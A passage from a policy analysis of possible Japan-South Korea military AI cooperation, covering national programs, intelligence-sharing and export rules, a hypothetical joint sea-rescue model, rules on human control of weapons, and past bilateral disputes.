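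Kim replies that an ACSA would not require South Korea to support Japan and the United States over Taiwan, and proposes saying so in the text. This is a fair answer to the charge that the pact would create an obligation, but it is less convincing on the wider worry about Beijing's reaction. Kim's strongest argument for the pact rests on the possibility of simultaneous crises in Korea and the Taiwan Strait, so Beijing would have reason to see the pact as directed partly at China, even with the disclaimer.

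### Whether AI was the safe choice

The June statement leaves out colonial history, the islets and the supply pact. The ministers may have included AI because the public would not object and because they could not agree on the harder items, but this is an inference. Jeon comes close to this view, describing a pattern in which the two sides widen practical cooperation while Seoul treats the supply pact as a ceiling, but does not say that the ministers chose AI for that reason.

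The ministers promised only more talks on AI, so neither had to defend the presence of foreign troops. The agreement also let Ahn show progress without having to justify the pact. An agreement about technology sounds modern and, unlike one about Japanese ammunition, has no obvious connection with the colonial period.

The timing fits less well, because the ministers first put AI on their list in September 2025, eight months before the supply pact became a public issue between Lee's government and Tokyo, so they did not add it as a late replacement. AI cooperation is also politically safe only while it stays vague. South Koreans who object to Japanese fuel trucks would be unlikely to welcome Japanese software that helped pick targets on the peninsula. If officials propose something concrete, they could face the same objections about history and trust that have held up the supply pact.

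### Where the sides part

Neither government disputes that North Korea is dangerous, and South Korean presidents and ministers have accepted that some cooperation with Japan is useful. Lee also agrees with Tokyo that the supply pact (ACSA) would have practical value. The two governments disagree about what should come first. Japan wants to build military procedures now and expects trust to grow as they are used, while Lee wants Japan to earn trust first, at least before South Korea signs the pact. The protesters reject closer defense ties altogether, so changing the order would not win them over.

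The two governments disagree more deeply about China, because Japan wants the partnership to help deter Beijing and many in Seoul want to limit it to North Korea. Written safeguards could reduce that disagreement, but only if South Koreans believed that both governments would respect them in a crisis over Taiwan.

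## What the two militaries could do together on AI

Japan and South Korea could start practical work on AI without a new treaty if they chose a task such as rescue at sea. They already have an agreement for exchanging classified information, GSOMIA, and Japan's export rules allow joint research with a partner country. But the two governments have not published rules on what either side may do with a model trained on the other's data. They would also need a reason to work together, since each is building its own AI programs.

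### South Korea's program

South Korea's defense ministry calls its plan "defense AX", short for AI transformation. In August 2025 the ministry said it had put its AI work under its Office of Advanced Power Planning and would let outside experts apply to run it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*. Ahn chaired a review of the plan in November. In the short term, officials wanted to use AI for paperwork, open research hubs and adopt commercial products faster, according to South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025). In the longer term, they hoped to have software assistants that support the minister's decisions and help commanders in battle, along with more weapons that use AI.

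South Korea's defense ministry opened the first of five research hubs on October 12, 2026, in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Researchers there will work with Ajou University to train humanoid and multi-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and look for hazardous chemicals, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). The other hubs will cover command and control, AI agents, maritime logistics and automatic target recognition for the air force. South Korea has changed defense ministers since the June meeting with Koizumi, and the new minister, Kang Shin-chul, led the opening and is now responsible for the plan.

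A separate program, AX Sprint, pays companies to adapt civilian AI products for military use. It has 20 projects and 40 billion won (about $30 million) in government money through 2027. The best known is a military smartphone from a group led by Samsung SDS, an IT services company. According to Kim's (2026) report for the news site Edaily, *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*, a soldier could use the phone to fly drones from several manufacturers, which now need separate controllers. The phone would also interpret between Korean and American troops. Other projects turn drone footage into 3D maps, analyze public sources of intelligence and predict when equipment will wear out.

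The largest sums go to "manned-unmanned teaming", in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together. A crewed vehicle might send a robot ahead to scout a road. South Korea's defense ministry proposed 340.2 billion won for AI-based teaming in 2026, 78 percent more than the year before, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025). For 2027 it proposed 772.7 billion won for teaming and other AI-based systems, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the second covers more than teaming. The ministry put the like-for-like increase at 55.5 percent.

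On December 2, 2026, the National Assembly set the 2027 defense budget at 72.6 trillion won. Lawmakers cut the ministry's request by a net 621.8 billion won, mainly because a stronger won had made foreign weapons cheaper, according to The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026). If they did not change the proposed AI spending, it makes up about 1 percent of the total.

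Some projects have much less money than these totals suggest. In July the government chose Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, an uncrewed ground vehicle, for the army. The arms procurement agency then requested 8.8 billion won for the project's 2027 budget, but the government's budget proposal included only 350 million, Financial News (2026) reported.

South Korea also wants many drones. Two days before the June talks with Koizumi, the ministry announced drone training for all 500,000 service members, according to Bahk (2026) in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*. In November it replaced its drone command with a smaller agency that will test drones and help the armed services buy them faster. The military plans to acquire more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, according to Bahk (2026) in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*. A ministry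 official told Bahk that delays in fielding drones and AI were "a serious problem". Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense and Security Forum questioned whether the military understood modern drone warfare at all. South Korea's military struggles to buy domestic drones quickly, and it is unlikely to move faster on a project with Japan.

Companies also need military recordings to train their models, and the ministry has been working to give them easier access since at least 2025. It offers companies a place to test their products and hopes to get new technology sooner in return. Officials also want to help the domestic AI industry enter the defense market, according to the Edaily report, so a Japanese company would be an unlikely early partner.

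### Japan's program

Japan's defense ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy lists seven priority uses: detecting and identifying targets, gathering and analyzing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity and office work. The ministry's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency runs research and buys equipment.

On August 31, 2026, Japan's Defense Ministry requested a record 8.9 trillion yen ($55.6 billion) for the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. It wants cheaper unmanned weapons and faster battlefield decisions, partly because its forces are short of people (Yamaguchi, *Now it wants AI, underwater attack drones and government-owned weapons factories*, 2026). The final budget will probably be larger. The ministry left many items unpriced because the government plans to revise its three main security documents first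 (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Min. to Seek Record 8.9 T. Yen*, 2026).

Japan's main unmanned program is SHIELD, a network of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater craft for defending the country's coasts. The defense ministry aims to have it in place during fiscal 2027 and budgeted 100.1 billion yen for it in fiscal 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026). Army Recognition's *Japan FY2026 defense budget positions SHIELD drones as core pillar* gave figures of 128.7 billion yen for SHIELD and 312.8 billion yen for unmanned defense as a whole. Those appear to be the sums the ministry first requested.

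In its 2027 request, the ministry asks for 292.2 billion yen to buy 17 SeaGuardians, large American surveillance drones that patrol over the sea. The purchase would cost almost three times as much as that year of SHIELD. The ministry also said it wants to make "the greatest use of unmanned assets in the world", according to Shephard Media's *Japan’s FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline*.

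### Common needs and rival companies

Both militaries are turning to machines because their countries have fewer young people to recruit. Both want large numbers of drones and help with logistics, and both have long coastlines to watch. They are also interested in automatic target recognition, but this is the hardest to share because revealing how the software recognizes targets can help others fool it.

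Neither country has announced a role for the other in these programs. For many tasks, the United States is a more natural partner because its forces already operate with both militaries. That is why the Samsung phone will translate for American troops.

The two defense industries also compete abroad. Australia considered designs from both countries for its new frigates, dropped the South Korean one in 2024 and chose the Japanese one in 2025. South Korea has sold tanks and howitzers to Poland, and Hanwha demonstrated the Arion-SMET in Romania in May 2026. Japan's own restrictions kept its arms exports much smaller for decades, but it relaxed them in April 2026, so its companies can now bid for more of the same contracts. Companies in both countries will not want to give model code or training data to a rival bidder. Search and rescue is easier in this respect because neither country's arms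 sales depend on it.

### What the existing agreements allow

#### GSOMIA

GSOMIA sets out how each government must protect the classified military information it receives from the other, but it does not require either to share any. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text in *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*.

The pact covers defense information that either government has marked as classified, in any form, including "equipment or technology". Sensor recordings and software are therefore covered if they are marked as classified. The table of equivalent markings has two levels, secret and confidential, and omits South Korea's highest military classification.

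Four of the rules matter most for AI:

- The receiving government may use the information only for the purpose for which it got it, unless the sender agrees in writing to another use.
- It may not release the information to any government, company or person of a third country without written approval. Japan would need South Korea's permission to process such data with an American cloud company.
- Before giving the information to a contractor, it must check the company's security, make sure that everyone with access has a clearance, and inspect the site regularly.
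- When it no longer needs the information for the original purpose, it must return or destroy it.

South Korea's plan to open defense data to companies would therefore need a separate, stricter track for anything classified that came from Japan.

The last rule is hard to apply to machine learning. A navy can delete the images it received, but a model trained on them keeps what it learned and may have memorized parts of them. The 2016 pact has rules for burning and shredding documents but none for trained models. Officials could add such rules without amending the pact, because it lets the responsible agencies make "supplemental implementing arrangements".

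GSOMIA renews automatically every year unless either government gives 90 days' notice to end it. Seoul gave notice in 2019 but then suspended the decision. Information already exchanged stays protected even if the pact ends.

#### Missile warning data

Before GSOMIA, the two militaries exchanged secrets about North Korea through the United States. Under the three countries' defense ministries' *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement Concerning the Nuclear and Missile Threats* (2014), Japan or South Korea gives information to the Pentagon, which marks it with an American classification and passes it to the other country. The arrangement is not legally binding and covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats.

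On December 19, 2023, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced that they had "fully activated" a system for sharing missile warning data in real time, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense (2023). North Korea had launched an intercontinental missile the day before, according to Yang's *South Korea, US, and Japan to Share North Korean Missile Information*.

The sharing of missile warning data is the best evidence that the two militaries can link their systems when they need to. But that data consists mainly of where a missile came from and where it is going. Training a model takes large archives of recordings, which reveal much more about the sensors. The 2014 arrangement is for information about missile threats, so the governments also could not use it to send rescue images.

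#### Japan's export rules

GSOMIA deals only with sending classified information safely and does not give permission to export military equipment or technology. Japan controls those exports through a policy called the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology, which it revised on April 21, 2026.

Until then Japan limited exports of finished equipment to five categories: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. Officials may now in principle approve the export of any finished product, but they distinguish between "arms", which can kill people or destroy objects, and everything else. Arms may go only to countries that have signed an agreement to use Japanese equipment in line with the UN Charter. Japan had such agreements with 17 countries, according to the Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology*,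 but not with South Korea.

Canada was not on that list either, but by June 24 it had a transfer agreement in force, according to *Japan-Canada Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Defense. Koizumi and his Canadian counterpart welcomed the agreement and agreed to look for joint projects. Four days later in Seoul, Koizumi reported only discussions on equipment. Seoul's account of the vice ministers' talks in October, carried by The Korea Herald, did not mention a transfer agreement.

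Without one, Japan cannot sell South Korea a finished armed drone. It could still develop such a drone with South Korea. The National Security Council of Japan's *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2014), as amended in April, exempt deliveries to a partner in joint development. Under the guidelines, joint development includes joint research and even the technical information that partners exchange for a feasibility study. Officials can also share technical information while still working out a project with another government, because Japan considers the security risk very small at that stage.

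The exemption covers deliveries to the partner but not the partner's later sales to other countries. If the two countries built an armed drone together, South Korea would need Japan's consent to sell it to Poland, which was not among the 17 countries in April. South Korean companies that depend on exports would have good reason to build the drone alone.

South Korea has its own export controls, so a joint project would need approval in Seoul as well as in Tokyo.

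### An illustration: finding people lost at sea

The two navies could build a model that spots people in the water, life rafts and disabled boats in images from ships, aircraft and drones, though neither government has announced such a project. They have already revived their joint rescue exercise, and the model could help in real rescues. Spotting people in the water is hard because a person's head is about 25 centimeters across, so it is only two or three pixels wide in an image where each pixel covers 10 centimeters. Recordings of real accidents are also rare, and a model trained on images from one navy's cameras may do badly on images from the other's, so each navy would gain from the other's data.

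Each navy can record its own patrols under national law. At the next exercise, both navies could also film the same dummies and rafts. The exercise plan would need to state who keeps the recordings. The images would show how much detail each navy's cameras capture at a given distance, and a large collection could also reveal where and when each navy patrols.

This is a delicate subject for the two navies. In the 2018 radar dispute, the South Korean warship was helping a drifting North Korean boat when the Japanese plane approached. Both governments later published video to support their versions. GSOMIA's limit on other uses would forbid publishing such recordings only if they were classified.

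People label each raft or swimmer in the images to teach the model what to look for. The two navies would need common definitions, because a small boat with its engine off could be in distress, fishing, or smuggling. No existing agreement covers this, though a short technical document would be enough. Each side would reveal something about how it judges suspicious boats, and anyone labeling classified images would need a security clearance.

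Each navy decides which of its own images are secret. It could remove the time, position and camera settings and release the rest as unclassified. That would make sharing easier, but the model would learn less without the aircraft's height, which affects how large a swimmer should appear in an image. GSOMIA would also no longer cover the images, so the navies would need a separate written arrangement to stop each other from passing them on. They would also have to agree on how to classify the combined collection, which could reveal more than any single image.

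GSOMIA allows the navies to send each other classified images through government channels if they use encryption and approved computer systems. Japan would also have to check whether it was exporting military technology, which its National Security Council's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2014) defines as technology for designing, producing or using arms. Pictures of life rafts probably fall outside that definition, but details of a warship's sensors might not. If the cameras were American, the navies might also need Washington's permission.

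The simplest way to train a shared model is to put all the images on one computer, but then one navy has to hand over its archive. With federated learning, both navies start with the same model and train it on their own images. They exchange only the changes to the model, average them and repeat the process. Each navy keeps its images, although the changes can still leak information about them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a 2019 paper by Ligeng Zhu and colleagues, showed that an outsider could sometimes reconstruct training images from these changes.

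With either method, GSOMIA would permit the exchange and Japan's guidelines would allow the joint research. But the two countries lack a project agreement that settles who owns the model, whether each side may retrain it and what happens to it if the project ends.

The navies would test the model on images it had not seen. Suppose a search produces 100,000 images, 20 of which show a person. If the model finds 19 of them but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other images, the crew has to check about 1,000 empty ones. The navies would have to agree on how many false alarms they could accept. The results would show in what weather and at what distance each navy fails to see a small boat, so they would need protection, which GSOMIA can provide.

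Each navy could run its own copy of a rescue model without a live connection to the other. Japan would probably not class the model as arms, so the lack of a transfer agreement would not prevent sharing it. But if the software counted as defense technology, Seoul would normally have to ask Tokyo before using it for any other purpose. This restriction matters because a model that finds a disabled fishing boat can also find a boat carrying North Korean commandos. If South Korea wanted to connect the model to a gun, the two governments would be discussing a weapon, which would have a different approval process and different rules on responsible use.

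Sharing a live map of a search would take more work. The navies would need a secure link and rules on who directs the search, and they could not assume that the missile warning system would be available for this. They would need the supply pact only if they also wanted to refuel each other's ships.

### From policy papers to joint weapons

The rescue model is in the middle of the range of things the two militaries could do. The table starts with the least demanding.

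| Form of cooperation | What already allows it | What the governments still need |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging published policy papers | The June statement is enough | Officials with time to meet |
| Comparing test methods and lessons learned | Japan's allowance for early technical information | Each ministry's decision on what to disclose |
| Sharing unclassified rescue images | Each navy's control over its own recordings | A written arrangement on storage and reuse |
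| Exchanging classified data for separate models | GSOMIA | Rules on models trained with the data |
| Developing a rescue model together | GSOMIA and Japan's joint development rules | A project agreement, money and export approvals |
| Running a live shared system | The same rules | A secure link and joint operating procedures |
| Developing a weapon together | Japan's exemption for development partners | Approval by senior Japanese ministers, terms for later exports and public support in South Korea |

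The law is not the main obstacle in the first three rows. Officials could compare test methods this winter if their ministers told them to, and sharing unclassified rescue images would require little more than a short document and some careful editing. Either step would be modest, but outsiders could see the result.

From the fourth row of the table on, the navies would have to show each other what their sensors can and cannot detect. They already trust each other with missile warnings, but there a delay could kill people within minutes, and the United States connects the two sides. Rescue at sea is also urgent, but each navy can do it alone, so a shared model would have to help enough to justify revealing the limits of their sensors. The navies could test this at little expense by training a small model on unclassified images from both sides and comparing it with models trained on each navy's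 images alone.

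## Rules for military AI in Japan and South Korea

The ministers' statements set no limits on military AI, so any joint work would fall under the rules each country already has. Some of those rules are binding, including the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which both countries have joined. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires each government to check whether it could lawfully use any new weapon it develops or buys, but it does not mention AI. Japan's defense ministry has written a procedure for applying such principles to AI. South Korea's ministry does not appear to have published one, although lawmakers there have proposed a law.

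### Japan's guideline

Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote in its July 2024 basic policy that AI's role is to support human judgment and that people must stay involved when the armed forces use it. The ministry declared "no intention to develop" fully autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human judgment, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets*.

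The detailed procedure followed on June 6, 2025, in Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025). It applies to machine-learning software in equipment that the ministry is developing, mainly prototypes. Officials take each project through up to three steps:

1. They ask whether the AI's output affects any part of the system that can destroy something. If it does not, they class the project as low-risk, and the office running it does its own checks.
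2. If it does, a panel that includes legal experts reviews the concept before work begins. The ministry cancels any project that fails.
3. A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and goes to a technical review by ministry staff who know AI, with advice from outside experts where necessary. The staff can repeat this review at several milestones, such as before they approve the design and before testing begins.

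In the legal and policy review, reviewers first check that the armed forces could use the equipment lawfully. For example, the equipment must be able to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the concept must include measures against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Reviewers then check that the equipment is not a lethal weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". It must allow an "appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command.

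In the technical review, staff ask whether the operator can step in at the right moment, whether the design discourages too much trust in the machine, and whether someone could later reconstruct how the developers trained it. The ministry suggests tools for this in an appendix, most of them from a Pentagon collection. One is a nine-question test of how much people trust a system.

The ministry does not define "appropriate", and its wording, which is nearly identical to a phrase the Pentagon adopted in 2012, allows very different arrangements. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the Japanese standard as a human "in" or "on" the loop. A person in the loop approves each attack, while a person on the loop watches the machine and can stop it. An operator on the loop who supervises thirty fast drones may have very little control. The ministry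 also says the rule reflects its current policy, which it may revise as international discussions develop.

A model that only looked for people lost at sea would almost certainly count as low-risk. If engineers connected it to a gun, it would have to go through both reviews. Software that ranks possible targets on a commander's screen but has no connection to a weapon is harder to classify. Officials could call it low-risk because a person has to relay its results to the weapon, or decide that its output still affects the weapon. The choice matters because people may accept such rankings without questioning them.

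The guideline has other gaps. It covers only research and development, not the purchase of finished equipment, such as the American SeaGuardian drones, or how units use it. For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry promised only to consider each case. The Japan Times pointed out that objectivity is hard to ensure because the ministry's own officials do the screening, and that these officials depend on companies to disclose data the companies may regard as intellectual property.

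Still, companies and foreign partners can read the questions in advance, as the ministry intended. It wanted to make the process predictable for businesses as well as manage risk. According to Hinata-Yamaguchi, the ministry also hoped to win over universities and companies that have long been wary of defense work, and to reassure allies who doubt Japan's information security.

### South Korea's exemption and the missing defense law

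South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. The version listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) covers transparency, safety and the assessment of "high-impact" AI, with fines for violations. But Article 4 exempts AI developed and used only for national defense or national security, and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which systems qualify.

The word "only" limits the exemption. South Korea's defense ministry is paying companies to adapt civilian AI products for soldiers, and a product that also has civilian customers might not qualify. A rescue model that the navy shared with the coast guard might not qualify either. Even without the exemption, the duties would fall mainly on the supplier. The act excludes users, meaning those who receive AI products or services, according to a guide by the law firm Shin & Kim.

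South Korean politicians have planned a separate law for purely military systems. In December 2025, a presidential committee on AI strategy called for a bill in the first quarter of 2026 and enactment by the second, according to *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026), a paper by Choi, a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses. Thirty-three lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill on January 27 to set a national strategy for defense AI and create a legal framework for it, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026).

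The bill then seems to have missed its deadline. The National Assembly's defense committee passed 19 bills on April 14, including one to support makers of military semiconductors. *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, does not name the AI bill among them, and there is no sign that it has become law since. The bill has sponsors from both main parties, so it probably has not stalled over a partisan dispute.

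The defense ministry has an office that could write rules. In January 2026, it created a deputy minister's post to oversee AI and a Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau for policy and data, according to Choi. The committee also planned a chief AI officer for defense. These changes were meant to speed up AI adoption, which officials thought was too slow because responsibility was scattered. In describing the changes, Choi mentions no rule on human control over weapons.

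In the meantime, the Additional Protocol still requires South Korea to check the legality of new weapons, including those that use AI. But a Japanese official planning a joint project could not look up what South Korean reviewers would ask about AI, or at what stage.

### Positions at international meetings

The two governments' positions are much closer in international talks. In 2023 they joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Poland in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to UN talks in Geneva. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Both countries also endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that year. Governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and to be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

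#### REAIM

South Korea and the Netherlands lead a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first two took place in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on February 4 and 5, 2026, with South Korea as co-host.

Governments at the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña could endorse "Pathways to Action", a non-binding document with 20 principles. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Spain's foreign ministry keeps a list of endorsements, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which later had 45 names, including Japan and South Korea.

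More than 60 countries had endorsed the Seoul document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña document. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that every earlier REAIM document had the support of at least one of them. It is also unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

The weaker turnout makes the document less important worldwide, but Japan and South Korea can still use it. One of its principles encourages governments to share information on how they oversee military AI, where national security allows. Officials from the two defense ministries could share this information at their next meeting.

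#### Votes and talks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly voted on three resolutions about military AI on December 1, 2025. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results.

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
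| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Neither Japan nor South Korea voted against the first two resolutions or abstained, so both almost certainly voted in favor. South Korea and the Netherlands first brought the second resolution to the UN in 2024. In the third, the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. Neither country was among the nine that voted against it, though either may have abstained. Both rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and the United States voted no.

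The United States also opposed the other two resolutions. It had supported a similar text on military AI a year earlier but now objected that the resolution could lead to global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Japan and South Korea are therefore closer to each other on these questions than either is to the United States, their common ally.

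Those votes are not binding. Binding rules would have to come from the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Experts will keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether to make them binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. A joint project that began in the next two years would therefore start without a treaty on autonomous weapons.

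In the same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. China, in its account of their talks, called for AI to stay "always under human control". No written statement released after the talks contained the military pledge.

### The foreign ministries' talks

Working-level meetings between their foreign ministries give Japan and South Korea a civilian channel for discussing AI rules. The first meeting resulted from a leaders' summit in September 2025 and a joint science committee two months later. It took place on February 5, 2026, the same day governments were signing the REAIM document in Spain.

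The officials compared national AI policies and discussed cooperation at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and G20, and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also discussed the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 to develop shared principles for companies that build advanced AI. They agreed to meet regularly.

The ministry's list omits REAIM and autonomous weapons but includes "physical AI" (AI that controls machines such as robots), which is also a priority of South Korea's military research. Diplomats could discuss safety standards for such robots with less controversy than soldiers could, and some of those standards would be useful to both groups. But diplomats cannot decide when a military robot may fire.

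### The argument over human control

Supporters of military AI in both countries argue that it would make their forces faster, make up for a shortage of recruits and reduce mistakes. The researchers who list these benefits also describe serious risks, and few people on either side of the debate want a machine to start a war. The two sides disagree about how much a human supervisor can control a machine that is fast and usually right.

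#### Speed

A North Korean missile can reach Seoul within minutes and Japan in about ten. Choi writes that South Korea wants AI to predict a missile's path, assign interceptors and filter out false alarms. A person cannot do those calculations in time, so missile defense is the strongest case for letting AI act quickly. A software mistake may waste an interceptor, but it could also cause one to hit a friendly aircraft.

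The case is weaker for Kill Chain, the part of South Korea's plan under which its forces would destroy North Korean missiles before launch. There, too, the military wants AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Choi warns that if Pyongyang believed the South could find and destroy its arsenal this quickly, it might use nuclear weapons early in a crisis rather than lose them. Hinata-Yamaguchi also expects faster decisions to make armed clashes in the region more likely.

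A supporter can reply that slow forces also invite attack, and that AI can calm a crisis by giving leaders better information. Choi suggests using it to monitor the inter-Korean border, where accurate data could prevent a false alert from leading to retaliation. Choi also recommends shared safeguards with the United States and, as far as possible, crisis communication with Pyongyang, which would be hard to arrange because North Korea stopped answering the South's hotline calls in April 2023.

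#### Too few soldiers

Both countries' militaries are short of people. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in the six years to 2025, and Japan's armed forces recruited only about half the people they wanted in fiscal 2023. South Korea already uses AI to analyze surveillance footage at some frontline units, which lets fewer sentries watch more of the border.

However, AI systems also require staff. Hinata-Yamaguchi notes that Japan's forces must hire computing specialists during a national shortage of software engineers, and must protect the data centers and networks the new systems would depend on. A camera that replaces ten sentries may still be worth buying, but some of the savings go to maintaining and defending it. It is also tempting to save money by employing fewer supervisors, which would undermine the promise of human control.

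#### Mistakes and misplaced trust

Japan's defense ministry argues in its guideline that autonomous functions can reduce human error as long as people remain involved. The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people, supports this. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot it down because they thought it was diving toward them, but the ship's Aegis combat system, which some Japanese and South Korean destroyers also have, had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing.

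During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the British aircraft as an incoming missile. American investigators later found that the Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. Japan and South Korea also use Patriots.

Hinata-Yamaguchi cites a third case, from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He doubted the report because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the system showed. A Patriot crew may not have a similar reason for doubt.

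A human supervisor therefore helps only with enough time and independent information to question the machine. Japan's technical review comes close to testing for this because it covers the timing of the operator's control and excessive reliance on the system. But the reviewers judge a prototype, so they cannot tell how a tired crew will behave after the system has been right many times. This makes rules for training and daily use as important as rules for design.

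#### Escalation through damaged networks

Choi also warns that because military AI depends on networks, an attack on one important hub could paralyze a whole command system. An enemy might intend only a limited attack, but Seoul or Washington could mistake it for the start of a larger war. A human operator would do little to prevent this, but designers can reduce the risk by spreading functions over several sites and keeping older systems as a backup. If Japan and South Korea ran a live system together, an attack on a server in one country could blind forces in the other and draw both into the same crisis.

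### Whether the rules fit together

The two countries' rules are compatible in principle. Both governments accept that the laws of war apply to AI and that people must remain responsible for its use. The rules differ mainly in procedure, since Japan has a published method for stopping a bad project and South Korea does not appear to have one. South Korea also has not publicly matched Japan's stated refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, though its international commitments suggest a similar position.

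The difference would hardly matter for a rescue model, but Japan's reviewers could cancel an armed drone project early on, after South Korea had budgeted for it. The two ministries would do better to hold the legal review together before either committed money. The later technical reviews would be more sensitive, because Japanese staff would need to examine the data and algorithms behind the South Korean parts.

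Japan's guideline would also stop applying once development ended. South Korea could then give its own copies of the drone more freedom to choose targets unless the project agreement forbade it. Japan could ask for its requirements on human involvement to apply to both countries' versions for as long as they were in service. South Korea could fairly ask for something in return, because the guideline does not control how Japanese units use the finished drone either.

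## Whether political disputes will interrupt the cooperation

A joint AI project would take years, and four disputes have disrupted defense ties between Japan and South Korea since late 2018. The two most recent led to a few canceled or downgraded events and lasted three months at most. Another quarrel would therefore probably delay visits and exercises without ending the talks on AI. The weak point in this forecast is that a quarrel has very little to interrupt while officials are only talking.

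| Dispute | What stopped | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar incident | Defense exchanges, for a time, and the naval rescue exercise | December 2018 to June 2024 | About five and a half years |
| Seoul's move to end GSOMIA | Nothing, though the pact came within hours of expiring | August to November 2019 | Three months |
| Refused refueling of the Black Eagles | The refueling and some smaller exchanges | November 2025 to January 2026 | Just under three months |
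| Koizumi's visit to the Yasukuni Shrine | The Japanese minister's expected trip to Seoul | August 15 to September 15, 2026 | One month |

### The radar incident

On December 20, 2018, a Japanese patrol plane approached a South Korean destroyer in the sea between the two countries. Japan said the destroyer had pointed its fire-control radar at the plane. Warships use this radar to aim missiles and guns, so an aircrew that detects it has to consider that an attack may follow. South Korea denied pointing the radar at the plane and said the plane had flown dangerously low.

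Defense officials suspended their exchanges only briefly, according to The Nation, but the argument went on for years. The navies normally held their rescue exercise every two years but skipped the one due in 2019 and the ones due after it.

The two defense ministers settled the dispute in June 2024 by agreeing to prevent similar incidents and increase exchanges. They did not decide who had been right, and South Korea has still not admitted to directing the radar at the plane. The two countries could have made the same agreement in 2019, but they did so only after the government in Seoul changed. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office in 2022, wanted better relations with Japan.

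Japan, South Korea and the United States switched on their shared missile warning system in December 2023, six months before the settlement.

### The intelligence pact in 2019

The crisis over GSOMIA began outside the defense ministries. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced laborers during World War II. Japan said the 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. It cited security concerns, but South Korea regarded the controls as retaliation for the ruling.

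On August 22, 2019, Seoul announced that it would end GSOMIA, its military intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. American officials publicly urged it to reconsider. On November 22, hours before the pact would have expired, Seoul suspended its decision but reserved the right to end the pact at any time. The two militaries could use GSOMIA throughout those three months. Yoon's government gave up that right only in March 2023, when Japan also agreed to lift its export controls on South Korea.

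A court case about wartime labor had nearly ended the most useful military agreement between the two countries. The pact's usefulness helped save it, because the United States had a strong interest in keeping it and North Korea was testing missiles that year.

### The refused refueling

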